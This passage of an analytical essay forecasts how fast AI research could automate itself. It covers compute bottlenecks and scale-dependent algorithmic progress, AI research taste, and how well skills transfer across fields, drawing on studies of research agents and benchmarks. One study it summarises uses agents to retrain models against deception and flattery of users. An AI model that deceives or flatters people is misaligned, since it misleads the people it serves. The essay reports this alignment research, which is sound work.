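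In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence that most past progress came from innovations whose benefit depends on scale. They were trying to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They took a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, removed its modern features one at a time, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most features reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older type of network, together reduced it by a factor of only 7.9.

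Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 put the difference at about 350 times. A second scale-dependent change, a better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training data, reduced the computing power needed by a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes made up 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

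If this is right, a shortage of chips hurts in two ways. Researchers may overlook the best ideas because they lack the chips to test them at the scale where they work. And even after finding a good idea, they need large training runs to get the full benefit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms add nothing once they get too far ahead of the company's training compute, so even brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for more chips before their discoveries were useful.

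The finding also casts doubt on the historical record that forecasters use to estimate returns to research. Suppose researchers invent the transformer and then find nothing else for several years, while companies train ever larger models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, as if researchers were still making discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year as training runs get larger, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow. A forecaster who credits the whole 63 per cent to research effort will expect too much from a larger research workforce with the same chips.

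Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models, and their largest figures depend on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change those figures a lot, and better training settings might too. They ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000 figure, had considered whether new algorithms change how performance grows with scale. Its fits to data on past models suggested that the effect was negligible.

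The experiments also weaken the strongest reading of their own result, because the transformer's steeper improvement was already visible in models that were tiny by commercial standards. A company could spot some scale-dependent innovations with little compute by testing each idea at several small sizes and looking at the trend. This wouldn't work for an idea that shows no promise until the model is large. Reasoning training may be one such idea, since it would probably have done little for a model as weak as OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019.

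Anson Ho suggested that example in a February 2026 newsletter essay for Epoch AI about what the findings mean for a software intelligence explosion. He saw two errors in earlier estimates of *r*, the number that must exceed 1 for AI research to accelerate by itself. Many were based on software becoming three times as efficient each year, whereas his best guess was ten times, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. Correcting this would raise *r* several-fold. But the estimates also included gains that came from larger training runs rather than from researchers' work, and correcting that would lower *r* by an unknown amount.

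Ho concluded that an explosion was less likely than he had thought, though still possible. He put the chance of software improving by five orders of magnitude in a year at about 15 per cent. But part of his argument favours a short gap. He thought that better training data, rather than better algorithms, might explain much of the progress, and the evidence for scale dependence comes from algorithms. If AI coders can build better training environments without larger runs, the bottleneck may not apply to them, although better data could also turn out to depend on scale.

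### Ways to do more with the same chips

People who expect a short gap accept that chips are scarce, but think cheap labour would let a company get more out of them. The most important way to do this would be to run smaller experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, a company that can predict a full-size result from a run a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many experiments. They treated this skill as fixed, and a fixed skill doesn't affect the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, the number of useful experiments could grow without any new chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and that more research could improve the methods.

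An automated coder could help a lot in working out which small tests predict large results, because that takes many careful comparisons and much tedious programming. But it would still need some large runs to check the small tests against. Ho quotes a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 and who warns that many changes look good at small scale but bad at large scale. This suggests that human researchers have not solved the problem, despite strong incentives to do so.

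Cutting waste is easier. AI can catch bugs and stop failed runs early, which Kokotajlo and Lifland counted in their estimate of the coder's speed-up. It can also rewrite the low-level code that runs on the chips. AlphaEvolve, a coding system from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. Savings of this kind soon run out. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, perfect code could only double its speed. Cutting waste can therefore shorten the gap by some months, but it can't support research that is hundreds of times faster.

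A company could also turn to research that needs less computing power, as Lifland expects, such as building training environments, cleaning data or improving a finished model instead of training a new one. This is a reason to think the elasticity is higher for a whole company than for any one project, since the company can move between projects even if each needs a fixed mix of labour and chips. How much this helps depends on how much progress is possible in the areas that need little computing power. A company that has to find a successor to the transformer may not be able to do so without large experiments.

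Finally, the company can get more chips. The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3 times a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use. This growth makes little difference if the gap is three months, but over three years it would multiply the stock by about 36, enough to relieve the shortage considerably even if labour could not replace chips at all. A company in a hurry could also move chips from serving customers to running experiments.

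A company with more chips would not necessarily be able to run more full-size experiments. The computing power used in training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, faster than the stock of chips has grown recently. If both trends continued and companies kept dividing their chips in the same way, each could run fewer full-size experiments every year. To run more, a company would have to stop enlarging its biggest training runs for a while and use the new chips for research.

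### Observations that would settle it

Cunningham and colleagues propose the most direct test, in which an AI company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power for experiments, then compare their progress. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour, or asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

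The survey would be cheap, but doubling is too small a change to reveal much. In the worked example, twice the labour raises output by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46 per cent if it is 2, and managers cannot guess that precisely. The difference becomes obvious only when labour grows a hundredfold or more. Questions about a single large cut in computing power also reveal little about the elasticity. In the poll behind *AI 2027*, the typical researcher expected to keep 60 per cent of the usual pace with a tenth of the computing power. That answer fits an elasticity of 0.5 if chips have a weight of 0.07, and an elasticity of 1 if they have a weight of 0.22. A thousandfold increase in labour would then raise output about 13 times in the first case and more than 200 times in the second.

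Companies may already be producing better evidence by accident. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research computing spent on AI coding could show whether labour can substitute for chips, provided that the number and size of its experiments changed much less. If its software then began to improve several times faster, labour would seem to be a good substitute. If progress barely changed, chips would seem to be the limit, and opening a large new data centre should speed up research even if the company added no researchers or AI coders. Both comparisons need care, because the AI coders were also becoming more capable, and a company tends to add chips, staff and AI labour at the same time.

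It would also need figures that companies do not publish. Cunningham and colleagues say the most important are how fast the companies' algorithms have improved recently, how the companies divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how much AI contributes to the research. Measurements of progress would have to compare training runs of the same size. Otherwise, scale-dependent gains from larger runs would look like the work of AI coders.

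A company could test the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions more directly by tracking how the size of the smallest experiment that reliably predicts a full-size result changes as its largest runs grow. If that experiment stays about the same size, raw computing power is the better measure, and labour can probably make up for much of the shortage. If it has to grow in step with the largest runs, faster coding will soon leave the company waiting for chips.

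## Whether AI systems that code well can also choose good research

A company short of chips can get more out of them by choosing better experiments. For this reason, Lifland told AXRP, a very fast takeoff would probably come mostly from better research taste. But an AI can qualify as a superhuman coder without good research taste, so the length of the gap between superhuman coding and superintelligence depends on how soon AI systems develop it.

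### Why judgement is harder to train than coding

Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AI to learn to carry out experiments before it learned to choose them. Developers have huge amounts of existing code to train on, and they can check new code quickly, so they can create as many practice tasks as they like. In a common kind of training, an AI attempts a task many times and the training reinforces the attempts that score well. Running tests can provide the score for a program, but someone has to pursue a research direction to find out how good it is. If testing a program took a minute and testing a research direction took a month, one computer could test about 43,000 programs in the time it took to test one direction.

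The grade for a research direction is also less reliable. A good idea can fail because of a bug or too small a test, and a poor one can succeed by luck. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an analysis of *AI 2027*, notes that choosing experiments is hit-and-miss even for researchers known for their taste. If one researcher's projects succeed 30 per cent of the time and another's succeed 20 per cent of the time, an observer would need to see about 300 projects from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. Few people finish that many in a career, and an AI that learned only from the outcomes of whole projects would face the same problem.

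Research is harder to check than coding, but the difference is one of degree. Tests can't show whether a program is clean and secure or does what the scientist had in mind, and Kokotajlo and Lifland point out that a company with a superhuman coder must already have found some way to train for these qualities. Some research judgements, such as whether a change will lower a small model's error, can be clearly confirmed or refuted within hours.

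### Four guesses about what the coder would lack

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that humans alone would take about 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. This estimate combines four possibilities. The last column below applies their research speed-up, which rises from 5x to 25x during the step.

| What separates the coder from the researcher | Probability | Human-only years (80% interval) | Calendar time with AI help |
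|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 | None |
| Missing training tasks that need no more computing power than the coder did | 25% | 2 (1 to 4) | 2 months (1 to 5) |
| Missing training tasks that need much more computing power | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) | 6 months (2 to 18) |
| An unsolved scientific problem | 30% | About 5 (2 to 15) | 6 months (2 to 18) |

They accept that there may be no gap, because people are bad at guessing which skills AI will find hard. Training on code might also teach an AI research taste. Or great engineers and great scientists may plan their work and notice dead ends in much the same way, and differ mainly in what they know.

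If the AI coder lacks only the right practice, the company has to create tasks that provide it. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest tasks such as managing a team of AI coders, replicating a paper, improving on the best published result and predicting an experiment's result before it runs. A company could also take an AI whose training data ended six months ago and ask it which research directions have since succeeded. A computer can check the answers to some of these tasks, but for many the right answer is hard to establish.

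Training an AI to choose good research might be expensive. An AI might learn to code from medium-sized projects that would take a person months, but it might have to learn research from large projects that would take a team years. An AI company would then need better algorithms before it could afford the training.

The scientific problem might be how to learn from little data, since a scientist working on a new question has few similar examples to learn from. Or research might be so much harder for people to grade than code that AI needs a new way of learning.

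Kokotajlo and Lifland combined the cases in a simplified way that slightly favours a short gap. They replaced the three cases that involve a gap with a single smooth distribution, whose interval ends at 10 human-only years, whereas combining the cases directly puts the upper end at roughly 12. They also used the same rising speed-up in every case, although an AI held back by a scientific problem may not get better at choosing experiments until someone solves it. If the speed-up stayed at 5, five years of human-only work would take one year and fifteen would take three.

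### Agents given unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could carry out a whole research project. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. The first question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well developers can control them. The second was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles its training data. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of credit for running the AI, further credit for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

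They rejected both, giving the paper on personas a 2 and the paper on tables a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and had fixed nearly every technical fault they met. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The collaborators were less surprised by the rejections, since their median estimate was a 30 per cent chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

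The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents dropped these hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried and rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, then spent the remaining days arguing that no approach of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

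Each agent could also send its draft to a separate AI reviewer. The reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They never started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's own agent software. This agent did find a real dataset, but it also ran experiments too small to settle the question and made no new contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days.

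Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. The agents had to produce a paper, which may have pushed them towards publishing a negative result when they had nothing better. The core team includes Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and the team acknowledged that its doubts about runaway superintelligence could have influenced the study's design. But the scores were so low that a modest bias would not have changed the verdicts. The results are good evidence that by mid-2026 AI had become much better at carrying out research than at directing it.

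They are weaker evidence about a superhuman coder. Forgetting instructions, misjudging deadlines and sticking with a failing plan would also ruin a months-long coding project, so an AI that had mastered such projects would presumably have overcome these faults. It might still be unable to judge how strong the evidence for a paper has to be, or to redesign a failed experiment.

### Predicting which ideas will work

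An agent may choose a bad idea, or choose a good one and carry it out badly. Some earlier studies assessed ideas separately from their execution. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 language researchers to write ideas or review them blind. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. In their follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts carried out randomly assigned ideas, each spending over 100 hours and writing a short paper. After seeing the results, reviewers lowered their scores much more for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

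Expert reviewers overrated the AI's ideas. This is a problem for training research taste by having experts grade proposals, because the AI would learn to write proposals that impress experts, whether or not the research is worth doing.

AI systems can judge research ideas better when they are trained on real results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on past results, let it search the literature, and asked it which of two competing ideas would do better on standard tests. It chose correctly for 77 per cent of the pairs in the full test. OpenAI's o3, a stronger reasoning model without this training, did no better than chance. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, the trained system was right 64 per cent of the time and human experts 49 per cent.

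This supports the case in which taste needs new practice but no scientific advance. It also suggests that the human standard for this kind of judgement is low. However, o3's failure is evidence against the hope that models will develop taste without being trained for it, at least in models of that period. The trained system's accuracy fell to 64 per cent on unpublished ideas, which are closer to what a research company has to judge. A system trained on past experiments may also become less accurate as the field adopts methods unlike those it learned from.

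Comparing two ideas by their test scores is only part of research taste. Researchers also have to decide which questions matter, whether the test measures anything useful, and what to do after an unexpected result. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments failed mostly at decisions like these.

### Many cheap trials in place of good taste

An AI with poor research taste could make up for it by trying many ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattering users by agreeing with them. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed ways to retrain a small model and tried them out. Each attempt took about half an hour on one chip, and the agents could see each other's scores. The search lasted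 up to 48 hours.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on each of the seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of its lead is luck. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, because an idea scored zero unless it improved every one of several benchmarks without damaging the model's general abilities. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero.

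Another part of the study bears more directly on taste. Chen and colleagues started 30 new searches from a human researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so expert guidance on where to start had no detectable benefit on these tasks, which had a clear score and half-hour trials. The agents also didn't need unusual ideas to succeed. For example, nearly all of their methods for reducing flattery were variations on one approach from the literature.

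A simple calculation shows why this may not work for open-ended research. Suppose that the true values of ideas follow a normal curve, that a company tries *n* of them and that it keeps the one with the best trial result. Let *ρ* be the correlation between trial results and true values. The chosen idea will on average be

*ρ* × *e*(*n*)

standard deviations better than a typical one, where *e*(*n*) is the average maximum of *n* random draws from a standard normal curve.

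| Ideas tried | Trials measure true value perfectly (*ρ* = 1) | *ρ* = 0.5 | *ρ* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |

A scientist whose ideas are typically one standard deviation better than the AI's might pick one without testing it. An AI that tries 150 ideas would do better than this scientist if *ρ* is 0.5, but if *ρ* is 0.2, it would do worse even after trying a thousand. Trying a hundred times as many ideas only about doubles the gain, while making the trials more informative raises the gain in direct proportion.

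So quick trials can replace taste in choosing ideas, but only if someone has found a trial that predicts what matters, and designing one also takes taste. In the study by Chen and colleagues, humans chose the benchmarks, and when the agents worked on only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on faults that appear only after an AI has worked for days, because each trial would take much longer. They suggest training AI to forecast an experiment's outcome, so that a company runs long experiments only for its most promising ideas.

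Under the same assumptions, a judge who picks the better of two random ideas 64 per cent of the time has a *ρ* of about 0.4. Using such a judge to pick the best of 150 ideas, without running any trials, would give a gain of about 1.1 standard deviations. Even modest skill at prediction could therefore save a lot of chips, if it works as well on a large pool of new ideas as on pairs.

### How the AI Futures Model estimates the growth of taste

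These studies tested specific models at specific times, but the length of the gap depends on how fast AI research taste improves. In the AI Futures Model, every tenfold increase in effective compute raises an AI's taste by a fixed number of standard deviations, measured across human researchers. If the best researcher in a thousand chooses experiments worth four times as much as the median researcher's, each standard deviation multiplies the value of an AI's experiments by about 1.56.

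In the model, AIs replace human researchers as they surpass them, starting with the weakest researchers. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly at first, then quickly once AIs surpass its typical researchers. An AI's taste could improve for years with little visible effect on research.

The AI Futures Project estimated how fast AI's research taste would improve from how quickly AI had crossed the human range in other skills. Lifland's August estimate was 2.3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. At that rate, an AI would take about 16 months to go from the median researcher's taste to that of the best researcher in a thousand. At Kokotajlo's estimate of 3 standard deviations, it would take about a year. Both times would be shorter if research sped up.

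The estimate depends a lot on which skills are used for comparison. In chess, computers took 30 years to go from beating a human in a tournament in 1967 to beating the world champion. In Go, they went from strong amateur play to beating a top professional within a few years. If research taste resembles skills that were easy to score and practise, the estimate may be reasonable. But skills with a long record of measurement tend to be easy to score, so the method may underestimate how hard taste is.

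Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* separately guesses that ten times the effective compute would raise an AI's skill by about 1.2 standard deviations, with very wide error bars. That is close to the figure of about 1.35 implied by Lifland's inputs from December 2025. The agreement is some reassurance that Lifland's figure is not an outlier, but neither estimate is based on measurements of research taste.

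Lifland told AXRP that the growth of AI taste "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at least", even though he considers it the most important influence on whether a fast takeoff happens. Part of the reason is that, in his view, AI was only just reaching the point where testing its ideas or its predictions about experiments would reveal much.

### Whether taste arrives with coding

If AI picks up research taste while learning to code, the growth rate after the coding milestone matters much less. Kokotajlo thought it reasonable to guess that taste would be starting to improve significantly by the time autonomous agents made coding ten or a hundred times faster. Under his settings in the December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model, AI had the taste of a median researcher at an AI company at about the point where it made coding ten times faster, which seemed right to him. He chose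 those settings himself, so this checks only whether the model matches his intuition. The group also assumed that if coding ability improves quickly, taste probably will too.

The experiments by Kirgis and colleagues offer some support for this view. Their agents could propose sensible hypotheses and, when used as reviewers, recognise the faults in a weak paper. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, the same model produced much worse literature reviews and writing, so extended reasoning helped, though it didn't fix the main failures. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as the missing score and train agents on it. Kirgis and colleagues could not test whether the reviewers can do this, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

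The same experiments also show that AI systems can be much better at coding than at choosing good research, since agents that could do all the engineering for a research project made almost no progress on its central question. The 15 per cent chance of no gap therefore seems reasonable, but a much higher figure would be hard to defend on this evidence. A short gap would more likely come from companies learning to train research taste directly, using results that a computer can check for the easier parts and AI reviewers for the rest.

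A company could measure its models' progress at choosing research without waiting for whole projects to finish. It could have each new model rank ideas its teams were about to test, and record the rankings before the results came in. Human researchers could rank the same ideas, which would place the model on the human scale that forecasters use. Repeating this over several models would show how fast the skill improves, a rate Lifland had to estimate from other skills. The company would also have a record of its failed experiments, which outside researchers rarely see because published papers mostly report what worked.

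## Whether skill at AI research carries over to other kinds of thinking

An AI with excellent research taste could be far better than any human at AI research but worse than a good lawyer, doctor, negotiator or laboratory scientist at their jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected such an AI to master other fields quickly, because most of its skill would carry over. They assumed this broadening would be half as large a step as going from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher.

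With their formula and central inputs, half a jump takes about 38 years of human-only research, or less than two weeks at the speed-ups they forecast for that stage. If broadening took three jumps instead, the whole step from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence would last about 17 months rather than seven weeks, and if it took five, more than seven years.

Dividing by a speed-up also assumes that the remaining work is research a company can do on its own chips. Suppose an AI needs ten rounds of practice to master some field, and it takes three months to find out whether it did well in each round. The AI then needs two and a half years, however fast it thinks.

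General skills that an AI uses in AI research, such as planning, spotting mistakes and learning quickly, might carry over directly to other fields, which would take almost no extra time. Otherwise the AI would have to build a training method for each field, and its progress would depend on the data and feedback available there.

### Scores that rise together

If general skill carries over, a model that is unusually good in one field should be unusually good in others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for this pattern in scores from the 39 tests combined in Epoch's Capabilities Index. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that best captures the differences between models. This sum accounted for about half of the variation, with fairly even weights on tests of science, mathematics, coding and games. In a separate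 analysis, Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of tests rank the models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same field and 0.68 for pairs from different fields.

A single underlying ability would produce these correlations, but so would training for each skill separately. If a company improves its models at both coding and law every year, its newer models will outrank its older ones on tests of both, even if nothing carries over between the two. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart rank similarly on almost any test, which raises the correlations.

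The same scores contain a second, weaker pattern, which Epoch AI nicknamed "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. These models did well on tasks that involve operating software, and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as weak evidence for the separate-work explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found that recent Claude models kept their advantage in coding, but the weakness in mathematics had almost disappeared in the two newest. Either coding skill had begun to carry over, or Anthropic had put more work into mathematics.

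*Domain-specific ECI* explains that Epoch AI scales its index for each field to match its general index, so these indices can't show whether the fields improve at the same speed. They also compare models with one another rather than with people, so the correlations would look the same even if all the models were far above human experts at coding and far below them at strategy.

### Training in one field and testing in another

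Experiments can separate the two explanations better than correlations. Researchers train a model in one field and then test it in another. The training uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to successful attempts.

Some results support direct transfer. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), training on mathematics problems, almost none of which involved programming, raised a model's score on a test of writing short programs by 24 points, from 58.5. Training on chat prompts raised it by about the same amount. The model's mathematics also improved in every version, mainly because it made fewer reasoning errors, not because it presented its answers better. But the quality of its open-ended writing depended on how it was trained.

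*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved models' mathematics, coding and science even when the training problems came from other fields, but improved their logic, simulation and work with tables mainly when they practised those tasks. The paper's explanation is that models have already absorbed much mathematics, code and science from the text used in their initial training, so practice in almost any field helps to bring it out. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, likewise suggests that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks mostly draws out and refines knowledge the model already has. If so, practice at AI research could improve an AI's work in fields with a rich written record, but would help much less in fields the model knows little about.

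Coding may also be poor preparation for work that depends on a lot of factual knowledge. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) sorted the steps in models' reasoning into types and measured how much the mix of types differed between fields, with zero meaning no difference. The difference was 0.69 between coding and knowledge-intensive tasks, compared with 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks and 0.18 between mathematics and coding.

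Training in one field can even reduce skill in another. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle-solving but often made coding worse. Training on code improved performance on most other tasks when the model had already been trained to follow instructions. Without that earlier training, the model's output format became so rigid that the graders often couldn't extract its correct answers. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training a small model on other subjects hurt its mathematics and science more than its logic and puzzle-solving, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that mathematics and science benefit most. The experiments used different models and training data, so the effect of one field on another probably depends on these as well as on the fields.

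How well skills carry over in agents, which act over many steps, depends on what the agents trained on. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained agents in one environment at a time and tested them in others. Most improved in the new environments, though much less than in the one they had trained in. But one model's score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI, a simple world of rooms and objects, because it no longer used the valid actions properly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open model, got better results with broader training. Training on about 2,000 varied tasks with software tools raised the model's scores on two other tests of agents by 7.8 and 9.8 points, while its mathematics, science and coding held steady or improved slightly.

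These experiments support some direct transfer, mostly between neighbouring fields. But they differ greatly from the case that matters here, because several used models that are tiny by commercial standards and none produced an AI that was superhuman in one field. There is even less evidence from coding agents. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) notes that most work on training them has tested them on benchmarks in the same format as the training tasks.

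### How the best coding models do at other work

The strongest coding models of 2026 are also very good at mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, and had helped to solve long-standing open ones. According to the software company MindStudio, it solved two, or 3 per cent, of a set of unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A computer or an expert can check solutions to most such problems, and the same property makes it easy to train models to code. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of ability in fields with ambiguous feedback.

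Unfamiliar puzzles are a better test of general skill. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games, the AI gets no instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. Two strong coding models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 0.43 and 0.18 per cent earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models often saw what an action did but failed to infer the general rule, or mistook the game for one they knew from training.

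GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in a minimal set-up where it had only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent in a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories with OpenAI's own tools. The first score is fairer for comparing companies' models because ARC Prize offers the minimal set-up to all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in the second set-up, the model needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels. The comparison group was drawn from the general public, not experts.

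AI could do most of a programmer's work while failing almost completely at these games, and then it mastered them within months. The early failures are strong evidence that coding skill doesn't automatically bring the ability to handle a new situation. The later success suggests that such a weakness may not last long, though that success is weaker evidence of transfer if OpenAI trained the model on similar puzzles. ARC Prize adds that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

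The newest scores for professional work come from GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts it 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. The two scores are not directly comparable. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113, the two ran at different effort settings, and the measure gives partial credit. Astra's predecessor, the September Astra, scored 59.3 per cent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI says the new model gains 5.2 points, so it would still miss about a third of the credit if the scoring is the same.

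Two comparisons among the November models show how much a model's coding skill can differ from its other skills. On a hard coding test, GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model from the same release, came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reports that Sol scored 57 and Astra 62 on a general index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led that index with 65, yet OpenAI says that Astra passed more than twice as many legal assignments as Fable did. A point on one test isn't equivalent to a point on another, and OpenAI chose which legal results to publish. Still, neither coding skill nor a high general score determines how well a model does in a particular profession.

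OpenAI also trained Astra directly in the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting, rather than relying on other skills to transfer. A version set up for lawyers did even better on the legal test. OpenAI claims that its models lead in computer use, which matters for the range of work they can do because most remote jobs are done through ordinary software.

OpenAI reports the best scores so far on two science tests, one of scientific work at a computer and another that uses real biological data and experiments on a simulated system. Neither requires the model to handle samples, choose a reagent by feel or notice that an instrument has drifted, so the scores are good evidence about the analytical part of laboratory science but almost no evidence about the rest.

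### Practice that a data centre can't supply

If skill at AI research does not carry over well enough on its own, the automated researcher has to create practice for each missing skill. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that this would prevent a rapid leap to superintelligence, because models become good at whatever they get to practise and automating AI research would not change that.

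Reed's example of how slow this is comes from Mechanize, a company that sells training environments. Mechanize says one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one observed failure in a leading model. But this work is partly coding, and at the speed and numbers that define a superhuman coder, a company with 1,000 researchers could in principle build 900,000 such environments a week. It would run short of chips for training, and of knowledge about what each environment should reward, long before it ran short of programmers.

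Knowing what to reward is hard because text usually describes work without recording how someone did it. Programmers leave behind their code and its history of changes, but negotiators and executives mostly leave commentary. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", Reed writes, meaning that no public archive records how start-ups negotiate their funding the way GitHub records how programmers write code. ByteDance Seed (2026), a Chinese AI research group, points out that even where data exists, it omits the trial and error and the interpretation of evidence by which experts reach their results, which people often call tacit knowledge. Even an algorithm that needed only a hundredth as much data could not learn from work that nobody recorded.

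The AI could simulate the missing experience, but it would need a way to check the simulation. Reed notes that even in coding, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular benchmark. An AI that used flawed tests to improve itself could appear superhuman but disappoint in use. Reed sees another problem with markets, where much of the relevant information doesn't exist until customers choose.

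| Field | What an AI could practise quickly | What takes time outside the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Finding facts and applying rules in documents | Learning whether a court or an opponent accepts an argument |
| Medicine | Diagnosing from past records | Following patients for months or years |
| Business strategy | Planning in simulated markets | Seeing how customers and rivals respond |
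| Laboratory science | Analysing existing data | Growing cells and running new experiments |

The speed and amount of feedback also vary within a single field, such as persuasion. A company can measure within minutes whether a short chat changed someone's mind, and can repeat the test thousands of times. A diplomat may wait years to learn whether their persuasion produced a lasting treaty, and has only one attempt to learn from.

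Reed's argument is strongest if AI research happens in a data centre cut off from the economy, but AI companies sell their models while they do research. OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra available to paying users on the day it announced the model. If companies gather practice data from customers in every profession before they automate AI research, the need for that data adds little to the gap between the two milestones, even if it delays both. But customers would have to share records of their work and its outcomes, which many law firms and hospitals will be reluctant to do.

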